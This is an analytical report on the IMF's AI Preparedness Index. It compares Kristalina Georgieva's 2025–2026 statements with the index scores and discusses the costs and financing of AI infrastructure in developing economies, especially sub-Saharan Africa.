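The same annex has the longest follow-up so far. Among 19 advanced economies, those with higher scores in 2023 tended to have faster labor productivity growth from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, a period more relevant to AI than 2022 and 2023. But this is a simple correlation across few countries, none of them poor, and nearly all the scores lie between about 0.6 and 0.8. It can't show what would happen if a country moved from 0.35 to 0.50, the kind of change the IMF recommends.

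Aldasoro and colleagues also found that, over the same period, better-prepared economies tended to consume a smaller share of their GDP. The researchers read this as a sign of investment-led growth. Export prices fell relative to import prices in countries with better digital infrastructure, apparently because those countries were importing so much equipment. The best-prepared countries may therefore also bear some of the early costs of AI.

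### AI use and national income

None of these studies compares the scores with how much people or firms in each country use AI. Liu and Wang (2024) studied use directly and found that low-income countries were notably underrepresented among users of generative AI, as one would expect from the index. But middle-income countries used it more than the size of their economies would predict. Because the scores follow economic development so closely, the index may underestimate how readily people in middle-income countries take up AI.

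Using a chatbot on a phone takes a mobile connection, but it does not require much of what the index measures, such as fixed telephone lines, research spending or low tariffs. Cerutti and colleagues point to Kenya, where the mobile payment service M-Pesa spread quickly among people who had no bank branch nearby. They also suggest that cheaper models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could help countries that lack advanced chips. But individual use does not necessarily raise productivity, and preparedness may matter more when a hospital or factory has to reorganize its work around AI.

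National income might predict who gains from AI as well as the index does. Melina observed when the dashboard appeared that wealthier economies tend to be better equipped, and economic complexity alone accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in scores. The BIS test doesn't rule this out. Its country effects control for the influence of income on a country's overall growth, but exposed industries might still grow faster in rich countries for reasons unrelated to preparedness. Adding income multiplied by exposure to the equation would show whether the index still had any effect of its own.

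Some countries score higher or lower than their income would suggest. Estonia scores 0.76, the same as Switzerland and higher than Norway and Luxembourg, though all three are much richer. Brunei has large oil revenues but scores 0.50, the same as the Philippines. A World Bank blog post lists seven low- and lower-middle-income countries that score well above what their economic complexity predicts: Ghana, India, Morocco, Rwanda, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Viet Nam. If the index measures something that income and complexity don't, businesses in these seven countries should adopt AI faster, and gain more from it, than businesses in other countries at a similar level of development.

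## How has Georgieva used the index to argue for investment in developing economies?

Georgieva argues that AI raises productivity in countries that are ready to use it and that low-income countries are the least ready, so incomes in rich and poor countries will move further apart. To prevent this, she says, poorer countries should build digital infrastructure and skills first. She gave this advice in her January 2024 post and repeated it at a series of international meetings from October 2025.

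### From Washington to Shenzhen

On October 13, 2025, the first day of the annual IMF and World Bank meetings in Washington, Georgieva told civil society groups that the IMF was "quite worried" about a growing gap in AI readiness between advanced and low-income economies. She said the gap was making it harder and harder for developing countries to catch up, and asked the groups to "ring the alarm bells" at home. Shalal (2025) reported the remarks for Reuters in *IMF’s Georgieva says countries lack regulatory, ethical foundation for AI*.

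Three days later she told journalists that low-income countries were at the bottom of the index, and that AI could raise productivity but also become "a source of divergence within countries and across countries" (IMF, *Managing Director GPA Press Briefing*, 2025). At a press briefing during the same meetings, she said that people without electricity and internet access "cannot be part of the AI revolution," a remark Gundani (2025) quoted in *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI*, a commentary for George Washington University.

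On November 23 in Johannesburg, she made the argument to the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies. In the IMF's *MD Statement G20 Leaders' Summit* (2025), she compared AI to "a tsunami hitting the labor market" and warned that a group of mostly developing countries was falling behind on readiness.

Her estimates of how much AI could add to growth have varied. In the October 2025 briefing she put it at 0.1 to 0.8 percent, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2025). At the G20 five weeks later she said "almost 1 percent," leaving out the lower end of the range. In her October 2026 post, she wrote that AI could add about half a percentage point to global growth each year for a decade. That totals roughly 5 percent, more than the nearly 4 percent in the optimistic case of the IMF's 2025 model.

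She continued this theme in August 2026, when she told reporters that the risk of falling behind on AI was "most profound" in developing economies, according to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026). On November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, she urged countries to "quickly prepare" their digital infrastructure, labor markets and workers. She doesn't mention the index in the remarks reported in MercoPress' *IMF’s Georgieva at APEC* (2026), but her advice matches its two foundational pillars.

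### Her statements and the scores

Georgieva's broad account of which economies are ready for AI fits the data. She placed advanced economies, China and most of the Gulf states in the top third, and China does outscore several advanced economies. Schindler and colleagues found that sub-Saharan Africa scores lower than any other region. They put Africa's average 13 points below the global average of 47.6 out of 100, but they describe Kenya, Mauritius, Rwanda, the Seychelles and South Africa as better prepared than their neighbors.

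Some of her other statements overstate what the index shows. She told journalists that it "ranks 174 countries," the number it covered at launch. Only 165 economies have had an overall score since December 2024, and the IMF advises against using the scores as a ranking. Schindler and colleagues likewise call the index "a diagnostic, not … a ranking." This matters little for her argument, because it depends on the wide gap between rich and poor countries, not on their exact ranks.

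Her description of the innovation pillar is more misleading. She said it covered innovation and how far it spreads: "is AI making a difference in transport, in agriculture, in healthcare?" At the G20 she again described it as the extent to which AI affects the rest of the economy. The pillar's indicators, such as research spending and tariffs, don't measure whether hospitals or farms use AI. A listener could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the IMF had measured AI's spread through 174 economies.

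Regions rank slightly differently on AI use than on preparedness. Schindler and colleagues used Microsoft's estimates of AI adoption, which start from AI activity on Windows devices and adjust for each country's mix of computers and phones. Sub-Saharan Africa, the region with the lowest preparedness, had an adoption rate below 10 percent, well behind Europe and North America but marginally ahead of South Asia.

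The claim that the readiness gap is growing can't come from the index either, because all its scores are for 2023. Georgieva may have meant a gap in AI investment, which she described in the October briefing as heavily concentrated in the United States. That gap is a good reason for concern. Schindler and colleagues report that five American technology companies were on course to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, while sub-Saharan Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's data center capacity. But a gap in data center spending differs from a gap in the skills, networks and laws that the index covers.

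In October 2026 Georgieva cited the index when she said that advanced economies are "three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries." Among the 75 economies with published pillar scores, advanced economies average 0.71 on digital infrastructure and low-income countries average 0.31, a ratio of 2.3. These figures probably overstate the low-income average, so the ratio in the full data could be close to three.

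The ratio itself means little, however, because it depends on where the scale's zero is set. If a different zero point added 0.1 to averages of 0.72 and 0.24, the ratio would fall from 3 to 2.4, although the gap would stay the same. Figures in ordinary units support her point better. In 2024, according to Schindler and colleagues, 38 percent of people in Africa used the internet, compared with 68 percent worldwide, and sub-Saharan Africa had 52 mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people, compared with 95.

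Her praise for India is harder to match with the scores. At the G20 she presented the country as a champion of digital infrastructure, but it scores 0.44 on that pillar, below the emerging market average of 0.53. Her description and the score can both be right, but her description doesn't come from the index. She may have been thinking of India's national systems for digital identity and instant payments, which have reached hundreds of millions of people. The index gives more weight to measures such as broadband subscriptions and phone lines per person, on which India does badly because many of its people are offline.

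She also told the civil society groups that the world was "falling shortest" on regulation and ethics. Across the 75 economies, that pillar has the highest average of the four, about 0.62, and innovation has the lowest, about 0.55. The 75 include many rich countries, which score well on regulation. Reweighting the three income groups to match the 2024 paper's sample of 125 lowers the regulation average to about 0.53, level with human capital, but innovation still has the lowest average.

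But these averages can't disprove her claim, because the scores are relative, so regulation could average 0.62 even if every country's AI laws were poor. Georgieva went on to say that the regulatory and ethical foundation for AI was not yet in place, and other evidence supports her. Schindler and colleagues found that by early 2026 only about a dozen countries in sub-Saharan Africa had drafted national AI strategies, and many countries with data protection laws struggled to enforce them.

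### What she wants governments and the United Nations to do

At the G20, Georgieva asked governments to develop skills, build infrastructure ("especially power"), and design taxes that encourage innovation without favoring machines over people. In her October 2026 post, she added unemployment insurance, retraining for displaced workers, and labor markets flexible enough for firms to recruit the people they need. She also wanted easier entry and exit for firms, including better insolvency rules, and more private capital for startups.

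The index has no electricity indicator, so the request for power goes beyond it, but the evidence for that request is strong. About half of sub-Saharan Africa's people lack reliable power, according to Schindler and colleagues. New connections reach about 35 million people a year, but population growth cuts the net gain to 5 million. About 78 percent of firms report regular outages, which cost them an average of 8.4 percent of annual sales.

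She wanted the United Nations to lead on a common platform for AI ethics and regulation, because she sees regulation as the area where the world is weakest. This also means the IMF, whose expertise is economic policy, would not write the AI rules.

### A high-adoption scenario for Africa

The most detailed IMF case for such investment is the July 2026 paper by Schindler and colleagues, to which Georgieva's October post links. They estimated the effect of AI on productivity over ten years by adding up the gains in each sector:

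productivity gain = sum over sectors of (sector's weight × exposure × adoption × savings on each task)

Exposure is the share of tasks that AI affects, and adoption is the share of workers or firms that use it. Under current conditions the formula gives sub-Saharan Africa a gain of only 0.2 percent, compared with about 1 percent in Europe. Schindler and colleagues then relaxed their assumptions:

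| Change | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Current conditions | 0.2 |
| AI affects more sectors | +0.3 |
| Faster adoption | +0.8 |
| AI raises farm productivity | +0.8 |
| **High-adoption scenario** | **2.1** |

With the extra investment expected to accompany higher productivity, GDP would rise by about 0.4 percent under current conditions and 4 percent in the high-adoption scenario.

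Schindler and colleagues use the AI Preparedness Index to describe the region's weaknesses, but this formula uses adoption rates from the Microsoft data and not the index, so the case for investment doesn't depend on the accuracy of the scores. It depends on whether better electricity, internet access and skills would raise adoption from below 10 percent to the rates the scenario assumes, which are similar to the 40 percent it assumes for Europe. Schindler and colleagues say this outcome depends on policy and is not automatic. They estimate the scenario's benefits but not its cost, so a finance minister can't tell from the paper whether the investment is worthwhile.

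The farming estimate is the most surprising, since agriculture has low exposure to AI by the IMF's usual measure. The argument is that AI can give farmers better information even if it can't do their physical work. In one study the paper cites, farmers who received AI-based advice by text message had yields 16.6 percent higher and incomes 23 percent higher than a matched comparison group. That study covered a single season, but randomized trials of digital advice in five African countries also found yield gains of up to 15 percent. Text messages work on basic phones, so some of the benefits may need much less infrastructure than data centers or fast broadband.

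### Who would pay

Georgieva expects governments and private investors to provide most of the money. In her October 2026 post, she says countries will need room in their budgets for infrastructure and skills, and that "with debt already high, policymakers will need to make hard choices." She supports public investment in AI research, alongside private capital, where governance is strong. In sub-Saharan Africa, she wants governments to attract private finance by improving the business climate and offering targeted subsidies and guarantees.

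A guarantee can bring in private money with little public spending at the start, but the government must cover some of the investor's losses if the project fails. Schindler and colleagues note that about half of the projects in the African infrastructure sectors most popular with private investors had public support, usually guarantees or shared financing. They expect AI to be no different. They also suggest using data centers as "anchor tenants," whose long-term contracts to buy electricity could persuade investors to fund new power plants. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion data center in Kenya that would run on geothermal power. Such projects could extend electricity to nearby communities or take power from existing customers, depending on the terms of the contracts.

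The poorest countries are the hardest to help in this way. Schindler and colleagues write that the case for mobilizing private finance is strongest in middle-income economies that can already borrow on financial markets. Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa received about 84 percent of Africa's $2.2 billion in venture capital in 2024. For governments with little money to spare, the paper proposes support from development agencies and other donors. It advises starting with cheap pilot projects in schools, clinics and farming while slower work on power and internet access continues.

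The IMF itself offers more limited help. In October 2026 Georgieva promised policy advice, training for officials and, "when necessary, financial support within our core macroeconomic mandate." IMF loans mainly help countries that are struggling to pay for imports or foreign debts. They can stabilize a government's finances, which may make investment easier, but they are not loans for broadband or power lines. At the G20 she pointed to 50 IMF lending programs, 21 of them in sub-Saharan Africa, as evidence of record support. Those programs serve general economic purposes, so they shouldn't be counted as AI investment.

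### Debt and investment

Georgieva's call for investment is in tension with her advice on debt. In a Singapore speech on October 7, 2026, she said the AI boom was bypassing most countries and also urged governments to rein in public spending, according to Fortune's *IMF chief slams' cowardice to make 'tough political choices' on AI* (2026). Eight days later, her post listed economic and financial stability first among three principles, ahead of AI adoption. A government can do both if it raises more tax or cuts less useful spending. That is much harder for a poor country with large interest payments and few taxpayers, and she gave no general rule for choosing between investments such as power lines and a lower deficit.

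Others want international lenders to do more. Rebeca Grynspan, who has led the UN's trade and development agency, said in GZERO Media's *Inclusion by design* that 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on debt service than on health or education. She called on the IMF and World Bank to "assume more risk" to help bring in private investment. *From Divide to Delivery*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the two institutions should move AI infrastructure "from the margins to the core of what they finance." That would suit the World Bank, which already funds infrastructure, better than the IMF. In Arab News' *How developing countries can make the most of AI*, Sirimanne and Tesfachew also ask more of donors, noting that information and communications technology receives barely 2 percent of aid for trade. They support targeted guarantees, as Georgieva does, and suggest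 that governments use digital systems to collect more revenue.

Another response is to spend less. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) warns that indebted governments have little room for costly AI industrial policies, whose full budgetary effects are often poorly measured. It recommends better governance and conditions that let businesses use AI productively. This is close to Georgieva's advice on the business climate but relies less on public spending. Gundani also stresses institutions, concluding from the 2025 meetings that countries must be able to regulate AI to benefit from it.

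The World Bank is more optimistic than Georgieva about the potential gains, though it names many of the same obstacles. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said AI had "thrown developing economies a lifeline," according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). According to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026), the bank's 2026 report said AI could help these economies achieve in a decade "what might otherwise take a century," but only if governments quickly closed gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. In October the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommended "small AI," meaning affordable tools for specific tasks, adapted to local languages and needs. Countries that do this could avoid the cost of building frontier models, but they would still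 need the electricity, connections and trained workers Georgieva calls for.
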